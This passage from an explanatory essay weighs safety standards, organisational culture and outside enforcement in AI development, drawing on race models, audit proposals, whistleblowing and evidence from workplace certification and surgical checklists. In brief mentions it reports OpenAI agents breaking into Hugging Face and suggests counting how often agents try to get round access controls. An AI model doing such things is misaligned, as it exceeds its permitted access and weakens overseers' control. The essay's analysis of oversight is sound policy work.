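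OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company is also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

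Some evidence supported OpenAI. Constantin reports that in the same week the company shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A company that treated its tests as a formality would be unlikely to hold back a product it wanted to sell. The decision does not answer Robinson's complaint about pace, because a company can hold back one model and still leave too little time for care between other releases.

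Readers disagreed about how far to trust Robinson. According to 爱范儿, a user of the social network X proposed that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should have to disclose their shareholdings. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, mocked people who speak freely about AI once they have made enough money from it. A financial interest may explain when someone speaks out, but it has little bearing on whether the account is true. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), the journalist Josh Marshall notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team explained the engineers' work to the public. Marshall finds him fairly credible because he came from outside Silicon Valley and initially doubted the most alarming claims about AI.

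Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, had made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Two senior insiders making similar criticisms more than two years apart are better evidence than one. However, people who are content with a company's culture rarely resign over it or write essays about it, so such testimony leans critical.

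Robinson wrote in the essay that he had never knowingly met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. This may be the essay's most useful observation, and anyone with access to the staff records could check it. It is more about organisational commitment than shared values because it concerns hiring, which new management could change within a year.

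### Objections to the idea of safety culture

Some sociologists doubt that "safety culture" explains anything. Susan Silbey reviewed the literature in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) and found that writers use the phrase to mean different things. Some mean the attitudes that cause people to behave safely, others an organisation that managers have designed to be reliable, and others something that emerges from everyday work and that nobody controls. A company that promises to improve its safety culture could be promising any of these.

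Other critics find the idea of safety culture circular. An investigator sees that an accident happened, infers that the culture must have been poor, and then cites the poor culture as the cause. Robinson's essay is open to this criticism where he treats OpenAI's failures as both signs and results of a broken culture. Researchers can avoid the problem by assessing the culture before any accident occurs, which the nuclear industry's later definition allows. They would still need to measure whether such assessments predict accidents.

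Silbey's more serious objection concerns blame. Researchers often measure safety culture through the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, frequently those with the least authority. This draws attention away from unequal power and conflicting interests within the organisation. Thiokol's engineers did speak up, but their managers had the authority to overrule them, so more training in speaking up would have made little difference. Similarly, an AI developer could survey its testers every quarter and run workshops on raising concerns while the head of product still decided every release.

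In *Organising for Safety: How Structure Creates Culture* (2019), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that an organisation's structure shapes its culture, which reverses the usual view. People's habits, in his view, follow from who reports to whom and what the organisation rewards. A safety engineer who answers to a production manager learns to worry about production. The same engineer will form different habits under a safety chief who reports directly to the chief executive, even without lectures about values.

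If Hopkins is right, the first view is much stronger, because a standard can prescribe structure far more easily than values. The EU code, for example, asks large developers to appoint a risk executive who does not also run research or product development. Robinson's first remedy is also structural, since a company can provide backups and planning time whatever its staff believe. But a standard cannot guarantee that a chief executive will listen to the risk executive. That still takes commitment at the top or pressure from outside, and Robinson, according to Talking Points Memo, argues that government regulation is required.

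Treating culture as a tool that a company can deploy raises a similar difficulty. Kroll and colleagues describe safety as continual effort, management and repair, and reject the assumption that the right technique can solve it once. They also criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which companies perform without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. A culture programme can easily become such a ritual, and adding one to an unsafe development process would be the same mistake as adding a filter to an unsafe model.

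These objections are strong against culture as an all-purpose explanation, but weaker against the account of how rules come to depend on judgement, because that account does not need the word "culture". One can ask instead who has the power to delay a release, how long a worrying test result takes to reach that person, how much time the schedule leaves for investigating it, and what happened to the last employee who objected. Two companies with the same certificate could give very different answers. Silbey and Hopkins give little support to the view that the certificate would be enough. Both are concerned with who holds power in an organisation, and an executive who can overrule a worried engineer can usually find a way around a written procedure too.

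## The case that standards hold only when enforced from outside

Supporters of outside enforcement extend this worry from a single executive to the whole company, because even a chief executive who wants to be careful faces pressure from rivals, customers and investors. They therefore want someone outside the company to check what it does and punish it for cutting corners.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how competition penalises caution. A developer that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors it needs to fund the next generation of computing power. Thomas calls this a collective action problem, meaning that all developers might prefer a careful industry but each loses by being careful alone.

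### Care, haste and the chance of detection

In a simple example with invented payoffs, two developers are preparing rival software agents, and each can either finish its safety tests or release early. If both finish their tests, each earns 6. If only one releases early, it takes most of the market and earns 8, while the other earns 2. If both release early, each earns 3.

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Rushing yields a payoff of 8 instead of 6 if the other is careful, and 3 instead of 2 if the other also rushes. Both therefore rush and get 3, although both would have got 6 by being careful. This can happen even when both are honest and care about safety, and a standard that requires care doesn't change the outcome if there is no penalty for breaking it.

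Now suppose a regulator fines hasty developers 6. Haste then costs a developer, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, which is 3 if the regulator detects half of all cases and 1.5 if it detects a quarter.

| A developer's choice | Earnings against a careful rival | Earnings against a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 2 |
| Haste, no fine | 8 | 3 |
| Haste, detected half the time | 5 | 0 |
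| Haste, detected a quarter of the time | 6.5 | 1.5 |

When the regulator detects half of all cases of corner-cutting, a developer does better by following the standard, whatever its rival does. If the regulator detects only a quarter, with the same rule and fine, a developer does better by cutting corners when its rival follows the standard. Following the standard is still slightly better when the rival cuts corners, so the likely outcome is that one developer cuts corners while the other follows the standard and earns much less. The regulator has to detect more than a third of cases to make following the standard the better choice against either kind of rival.

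The regulator could instead raise the fine. If the chance of detection is one in four, any fine above 8 would be enough to deter haste. But a company can only pay what it has, and Thomas argues that developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they could never cover the damages. For the worst harms, a regulator therefore has to detect haste before it causes harm. This is why supporters of outside enforcement care as much about inspectors and protected whistleblowers as about the wording of the rules.

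In a more elaborate model, one company's restraint also achieves little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. They take 18 months when racing, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly.

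The content of the rule matters too. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at racing speed. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research lowers this to 53.6%, while the common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a regulator could enforce a safety standard perfectly and still leave most of the danger in place if the standard did not address the race.

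### Where the example misleads

The two developers in the example choose only once, whereas real companies watch each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. They race when the danger is low. When it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer stable, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last. When restraint lasts, each firm holds back because it expects the other to start racing if it speeds up.

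This model has no regulator, so it counts against the claim that only outside enforcement can work. Rivals can punish cheating themselves, but they need to know what is happening inside each other's companies. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint may then survive only if that delay is short.

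Rushing can also lose a company money by damaging its reputation. Businesses that build products on another company's AI model share the losses when it fails, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among such businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that safety is a major reason some high-stakes fields adopt AI decades after its invention. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

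The sepsis tool also shows the limit of reputation, because hospitals were already using it when the problem emerged, and customers can punish only the failures they learn about. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) includes this limit in a model where journalists tell users whether a product is safe but are right only some of the time.

Liability works best for ordinary accidents. A driverless-car company can expect a lawsuit after a serious crash, since the victim knows it happened and the company can usually pay. Insurance extends liability to larger accidents, but only up to a limit. Thomas notes that private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and that the government provides further cover above that amount.

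Some leaders also value safety for its own sake. If the chief executive in the example valued care at an extra 3, they would choose it even without a fine. This is the strongest argument for organisational commitment, but the company would still earn only 2 against a hasty rival, and its investors might look for a replacement.

People may also respond to penalties less predictably than the table implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers found no significant difference in unsafe play between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

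In a further, unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. A short game is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave. But if companies followed the same pattern, stopping the first hasty developer early might achieve more than increasing the fine for everyone.

### Why a company's own checks are not enough

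Most checking of AI models still happens inside AI companies or on terms they set. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that internal auditing can easily become "safety-washing", an appearance of safety without the substance. They point out that nobody would let a business refuse an outside financial audit because it had checked its own books, or write its own accounting standards. They praise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, for trying to make sure that standards exist, but warn that it could leave the industry in control of their content.

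Manheim and colleagues' most useful point is that auditors should report dangerous test results even when the developer has fixed the problem. A financial auditor who finds a material misstatement reports it even if the company then corrects it, because the company's other claims are now in doubt. But an AI developer that gets a dangerous test result can add safeguards until the model falls below the company's own threshold, and outsiders may never hear about the first result. Manheim and colleagues say OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works this way. They would also treat it as a warning sign if a company had recorded no failures before the auditors arrived.

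The paper proposes an AI Audit Standards Board, partly modelled on the board that sets American accounting standards and issues guidance when new questions arise. Developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public would take part. The board would keep revising its audit standards, and audits would cover a company's management and safety culture as well as its models. The paper recommends this over direct government rules on the grounds that a board would adapt faster.

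The paper is less clear about punishment. One passage leaves requirements to regulators and lawmakers, while another calls for standard-setters to define tests a model must pass before development or release can continue. The paper also leaves open whether the board would accredit auditors or only publish standards. In the example, the board would improve detection, but someone else might have to impose the fine.

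Thomas proposes a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under a government agency's supervision. Every large AI developer would have to join the new body, which could fine members, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating. Small rule changes could take effect at once, though the supervising agency could still suspend them. Because membership would be compulsory, a careful developer would not lose business to a rival outside the body.

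Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, proposes a milder arrangement in which an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight sets standards and verifies voluntary audits. Making the audits voluntary is a serious weakness, since a developer in a hurry could decline them.

In a Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) argue that under voluntary self-policing an AI company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Their main example is OpenAI, which they say disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

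In both cases the failure affected someone outside OpenAI, who could notice it. No outsider would see a dangerous result in an internal test, so the company's own staff may be the only people who can report it. The commentary therefore also objects to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over their handling of confidential information. The researchers dispute the allegation. The commentary draws on work inside an AI developer and on helping whistleblowers, so its three writers all have an interest in the subject. Their account of how information reaches the public does not depend on who was right about the dismissals.

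Speaking out can cost an employee a lot of money. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI now states in its policy that employees may report to government agencies, and it runs an anonymous line for concerns. The policy still distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, and reporting evidence about an unreleased model could easily do both.

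Reporting a problem inside the company first is not necessarily safer than reporting it outside. AIWI, which advises AI employees, cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. The figure may be that high partly because many people start by telling a manager. LawAI, a legal research institute, regards legal protection for whistleblowers as a way to get information to the government with little burden on companies. In the worked example, a few more reports could raise detection from a quarter to above a third, with no change to the rule or the fine.

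### Objections to regulation

Thomas accepts that regulators know less than the companies they regulate, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret or exists only in employees' heads, and government pay makes those employees hard to hire. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who are former or current policy officials and researchers, make a related criticism of the FINRA model in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They observe that outside evaluators get access at a company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. They add that the science of testing advanced models is not settled, and that a certificate soon loses its value when the model keeps changing.

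This objection matters less when an inspector only has to confirm that a developer ran a test. Thomas suggests putting developers' safety staff on the committees that write audit rules, which would narrow the knowledge gap but bring the regulator closer to the industry.

That closeness can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would keep industry money out of standard-writing but let companies pay for shared testing tools. They would also tie companies' funding commitments to guaranteed access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. Manheim and his co-authors concede that their board would not solve capture on its own. Thomas replies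 that companies already influence policy through lobbying, which is harder for the public to see than formal rule-making.

Governments can also threaten an evaluator's independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the American government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Private evaluators may not have everyone's trust even when they are independent of the developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

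Regulation may also produce more paperwork than safety. Manheim and his co-authors warn that a numerical limit tends to become a target. If a rule caps a model's risk score and every further reduction costs money, companies will stop just below the cap. Even effective enforcement has costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines increase spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which could slow its spread. Its model assumes perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the problem of detecting violations. An essay in City Journal concludes that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible measures. Self-regulation would avoid some of these problems, but companies would still have an incentive to rush unless rivals, customers or courts penalised them.

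Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for serious reform of institutions, including regulators, rather than defending them as they are or expecting superintelligence to sweep them aside. They warn against protecting the status quo for its own sake, and one of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If they are right, a regulator that keeps such cars off the road to avoid blame for a crash may cause more deaths than it prevents.

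Kapoor and colleagues also argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A regulator might inspect a dozen large developers, but it could not inspect everyone who downloads a model and builds an agent with it. Hospitals and power companies that can keep working through a cyberattack are better protected even if nobody catches the developer responsible. Resilience offers much less protection against the irreversible harms that concern Thomas, who argues that regulators need to intervene before a dangerous model reaches the public.

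## What happens to accidents when a standard is adopted

If safety depends mostly on having a well-made standard, accidents should fall wherever organisations adopt one. If a standard's effect depends on commitment, culture or enforcement, accidents should fall in some places and not in others. AI standards are too new for a proper test, but researchers have tested these predictions on workplace safety certificates and a surgical checklist, where there are long records of injuries and deaths to compare.

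### Certified sites in the United States

OHSAS 18001 works much like ISO/IEC 42001, but covers hazards to workers. It sets no maximum injury rate, so a dangerous factory can hold a certificate. Its successor, ISO 45001 (2018), is very similar.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked records from large certification bodies to injury figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected between 1995 and 2016. The Bureau surveys a random sample of workplaces each year, and private employers are legally required to respond. The certification bodies supplied details of just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview with the chair of the responsible ISO committee. The main comparison covered only about 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification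 proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, probably because many sites did not appear in the survey both before and after certification.

The researchers used two steps to separate a selection effect from a real improvement. The first was propensity score matching, in which they estimated each site's likelihood of becoming certified from its recorded characteristics, then paired each certified site with an uncertified one that had a similar likelihood. The second was difference-in-differences, in which they compared how injuries changed in the two groups over the same years.

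Suppose a factory had 10 injuries a year before certification and 6 afterwards, while its uncertified partner went from 10 to 7.5, perhaps because the whole industry bought safer machines. The certified factory would presumably have reached 7.5 without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is the drop from 7.5 to 6, or 20%. A before-and-after comparison would have given 40%. Comparing the factory with an average uncertified one, which might have 9 injuries a year, would have given 33%, and part of that gap would exist only because safer factories sought the certificate.

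Viswanathan and colleagues found that sites that went on to certify already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites, and that certification then reduced cases by an estimated 20%. It also led to a 24% reduction in cases in which an injured worker had to change jobs or accept restricted duties. LRQA's interview describes the evidence of a reduction in the most severe cases as "rather imprecise".

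This is good evidence, but the method cannot separate the effect of certification from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A new site manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace the worn-out ladders. The estimated effect of certification would then include the whole improvement, which supporters of the second view would credit to the manager. BSI, which sells certification, overstates the research by treating it as conclusive proof. The ISO committee chair was more careful, and noted that the study does not show what changed inside the certified sites.

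The injury records may also be unreliable, because employers fill them in. A company can reduce its count of lost-time injuries by giving an injured worker a desk job the next morning. This may have happened in Alberta. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared 14,377 firms there that earned a Canadian safety certificate with similar firms that did not. Lost-time injuries fell 14% more at the certified firms, but disabling injuries fell only 3% more. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) suggests that firms may have used modified duties more, which changed the category of the claim. The American figures do not fit this explanation, because cases with a job transfer or restricted duties fell too. Certified American sites might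 still have recorded fewer injuries of every kind without actually having fewer.

Two safety programmes in Ontario appear to have helped different industries. Sivaraj and colleagues studied the newer one, which gives firms rebates on their insurance premiums for completing safety topics. Excluding COVID-19 cases, manufacturers in the programme had 19% fewer lost-time injuries than the trend at matched firms would predict, but construction firms showed no clear benefit. Macpherson and McLeod (2026) evaluated the older programme, which awards a certificate. Lost-time injuries fell 28% more at certified firms, but there was no effect outside construction. Either the two programmes suit different industries, or the results depend heavily on which firms joined.

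### Weaker results from Spain and Denmark

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) uses interviews that Spain's national safety institute conducted with managers at 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which had an OHSAS 18001 certificate. Certified firms averaged 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms averaged 62, a difference that chance could explain. Certification by itself accounted for about 0.1% of the variation between firms.

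Firms in riskier industries were also more likely to be certified. In construction, which had about 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, 45% of firms held the certificate, compared with 29% in public administration and education, which had 18 accidents per 1,000. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think firms in dangerous industries are under more pressure to look responsible.

This and the American finding that safer sites certify can both be true. Builders may certify more often than schools, while safer builders certify more often than other builders. The Spanish figures fit that pattern. Certified construction firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified ones. When the researchers controlled for industry, the link between certification and fewer minor accidents became statistically significant but remained very weak. The certified builders were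 also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee anyway.

The difference in study design probably matters more. The Spanish survey recorded each firm only once, so it cannot show how accident rates changed after certification. A builder that cut its rate from 200 to 150 after certifying would still look far worse than an uncertified school. The survey also treated each firm as a single unit, although a firm may certify only some of its sites. It relied largely on what managers told interviewers.

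Some of the Spanish figures need particular caution. Fatal accidents averaged 0.59 per 1,000 employees at certified firms and 0.05 at the others. A single death at a certified firm with ten employees would raise the certified average by about 0.05, so about a dozen deaths at very small firms could account for all 0.59. The number of certified firms is also surprisingly high. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) gives a worldwide total of 56,251 certificates in 2009, around the time of the survey. A sample of fewer than one in 200 Spanish firms would then have contained about 3% of the world's certificates. The survey deliberately included many large firms, which explains some of this, but some managers may have counted other safety systems.

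The Danish evidence is harder to dismiss, because researchers followed workplaces over time and still found no effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that became certified with 12,297 similar ones between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. Sivaraj and colleagues list this result as a 15% reduction, but nearly all of the gap existed before certification. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification, in which case the standard did help but the measurements started too late to show it.

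*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) used a single year's survey to match certified South Korean workplaces with uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had an internal environment more favourable to safety, but their numbers of injuries and deaths were not significantly different.

Certification therefore probably prevents ordinary injuries at some workplaces, but companies can't count on a reduction of a fifth. The selection effect is better established, since American and Danish adopters were already safer than comparable workplaces before certification. A certificate can therefore help identify safer companies even if it doesn't make them safer. A customer choosing between two AI suppliers might reasonably use ISO/IEC 42001 in this way, although nobody has shown that safer AI companies are more likely to adopt it. If governments made certification compulsory, a certificate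 would lose most of its value as a sign of safety, because careless companies would have one too.

Standards that change equipment may prevent more accidents than those that change management. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches. A saw guard, for example, protects the operator's fingers regardless of the operator's attitude to safety. This is encouraging for product standards such as ISO 26262, provided that engineers know which safeguards to build.

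### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is far more specific than OHSAS 18001. It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check for allergies, and count the sponges and instruments.

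*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study covered 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks.

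From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could explain, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Yet hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that.

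These figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they do not show that the checklist did nothing. If the measured drop was real, about 64 deaths were avoided in three months, which would be well worth the few minutes a checklist takes. But it is very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths in Ontario, as happened in the eight hospitals.

One possible reason is that Ontario's teams used the checklist less carefully than their hospitals reported. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations, and where deaths fell only among the patients in those operations. But completing the checklist may not explain all of that difference, because a team rushing to save a dying patient has less time for a checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. Why staff tick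 boxes without doing the checks has more to do with the organisation than with the list.

The patients also differed. About 61% of the Ontario operations did not involve an overnight stay, and a fifth were on eyes, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But among patients admitted to hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a similar proportional change that could again have been due to chance.

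The original study may also have overstated the benefit. Hospital staff knew that researchers were watching, and people often work more carefully when watched (the Hawthorne effect). The study also had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during those months would have been credited to the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, found that only four had a control group observed at the same time. No study in a developed country found a significant fall in deaths, while 75% of those in developing countries did. The checklist may help most where teams often missed basic steps before it was introduced.

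A randomised trial avoids several of these problems. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but chance could explain that difference. The trial suggests that a good checklist can prevent harm, at least where researchers help to introduce it.

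### Checklists with team training

Ontario did not require hospitals to train their surgical teams together, although nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Two American programmes put much more effort into teamwork. Surgical teams at 74 Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals received teamwork training that included checklists before and after operations, according to a summary by the patient-safety site PSNet (2014). In South Carolina, Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017) followed 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme for adapting the checklist and teaching teams to use it. Both studies had comparison hospitals.

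| Programme | Deaths before | Deaths after | Change at comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, checklist | 1.5% | 0.8% | No comparison |
| Ontario, checklist with compulsory reporting | 0.71% | 0.65% | No comparison |
| Veterans Affairs, checklist and team training | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% to 1.4% |
| South Carolina, checklist and team training | 3.38% | 2.84% | 3.50% to 3.71% |

The programmes covered different patients and operations, so their death rates are not comparable. But in both American programmes, deaths fell more at the hospitals that trained their teams than at the others.

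In the Veterans Affairs study, the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the others, and both groups finished at 1.4%. This makes the effect of training harder to judge, because a hospital with an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year whatever it changes. The medical journalist Paddock notes that the hospitals that most needed training may also have received it first. However, each additional quarter of training was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. A single bad year is unlikely to produce that pattern, though hospitals that had trained for longer had also had more time to improve in other ways.

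The South Carolina comparison is limited because hospitals volunteered and only some finished. A hospital that completes a long voluntary programme probably has managers who would also have improved surgery in other ways. Haynes and Edmondson's team found that death rates had followed similar trends in the two groups before the programme, which makes it less likely that such managers explain the difference but does not rule it out. Random assignment, which researchers have used for some workplace inspections, would deal with this problem better.

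Neither programme shows whether it was the training or the checklist that saved lives. To find out, researchers would need to compare hospitals that had only the checklist, only the training, both, or neither. Ontario's hospitals roughly fit the first group and those in the American programmes had both, but none of these studies had a group with only the training. An intensive-care programme in Michigan leaves the same question open because it also paired a checklist with work on safety culture. These results favour the second view, that a standard works better with organisational effort behind it, but they do not show that the effort would work without the standard.

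### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

All these studies count harms that happen often. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a tower for hours without draining any. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. Liquid overflowed into an old disposal system and escaped through a stack open to the air, forming a vapour cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers close to the stack, and injured 180.

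The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that BP's managers had used low personal injury rates as a measure of safety at the refinery while the risk of a major accident grew. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker reached a similar conclusion about all of BP's American refineries. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. A campaign to make people hold the handrail can reduce these injuries, but it does not repair a broken alarm. A company's injury statistics can therefore improve while it becomes worse at preventing explosions.

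Explosions are too rare for researchers to judge a standard by counting them. Suppose a refinery has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and a standard halves it. Over five years, researchers would expect 0.75 disasters at 300 certified refineries and 1.5 at 300 uncertified ones. The chance of seeing none would be 47% in the certified group and 22% in the uncertified group, so researchers could learn almost nothing. A reliable test would need roughly 47,000 refinery-years in each group, which would take 300 refineries more than 150 years. But if each uncertified refinery had ten injuries a year, that group would have 15,000 in five years, and a 20% reduction in the certified group would be obvious.

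Certificates may help in complicated plants. Lo and colleagues studied 211 American manufacturers with OHSAS 18001 and found larger safety gains where production was more complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there was little slack between steps. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in such systems. But Lo and colleagues studied the safety of individual workers, so their result is not direct evidence about explosions.

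For driverless cars, the injury studies are a reasonable guide. Minor collisions are common enough that researchers could compare companies before and after they adopt UL 4600, if enough companies adopt it and all report collisions the same way. Frequent software updates would complicate the comparison, because the car would change along with the standard. Software agents also make many small mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, and a standard might well reduce them. Fewer such mistakes would be weak evidence about whether an agent could one day escape its developer's control. Copies of an AI model also share their flaws, so one unusual situation could make many copies fail together. A million safe uses of one model are therefore less reassuring than a million safe days at separate factories.

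Texas City had warnings that someone could have counted. The Chemical Safety Board found eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack between 1994 and 2004, and high liquid levels in the tower during most earlier start-ups. An AI developer could similarly count how often its agents try to get round access controls, or how often its monitoring misses a planted test case, and compare the figures before and after it adopts a standard. One advantage of planted tests is that the developer knows how many there were. But there have been too few AI disasters to know which of these warnings predict one.

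## How an organisation can comply and be no safer

Statistics can show that a standard achieved less than hoped, as Ontario's death rates did for the surgical checklist, but they seldom show why. Researchers who study organisations have described five ways a company can comply with a standard and be no safer. Distinguishing them helps because a new clause that fixes one can make another worse.

### Compliance for show and rules that do not work

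In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep those procedures separate from daily work. They called this decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of it. Staff may not follow a policy, or they may follow it faithfully even though it has little to do with the result it should produce.

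Compliance is symbolic when a company adopts a policy that its staff do not follow. Signing up to a standard improves the company's reputation immediately, whereas changing the daily work costs money and few outsiders see it. The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's standing. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety, but for years the programme had no compulsory outside audits and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that the members were improving more slowly. The study measured emissions rather than accidents, and some members probably did change their practice, but people living near a chemical plant could infer very little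 about how it was run from its owner's membership.

When a company faithfully follows a rule that does not affect the hazard, the problem is harder to spot because every record is genuine. Bromley and Powell expected this kind of compliance to become more common as outside pressure grew. Once auditors check whether staff follow a policy, the company can no longer ignore it, but the auditors may never check whether the policy works. This is a problem for supporters of outside enforcement, since a stricter inspector could make companies spend time and money obeying a useless rule they had previously ignored.

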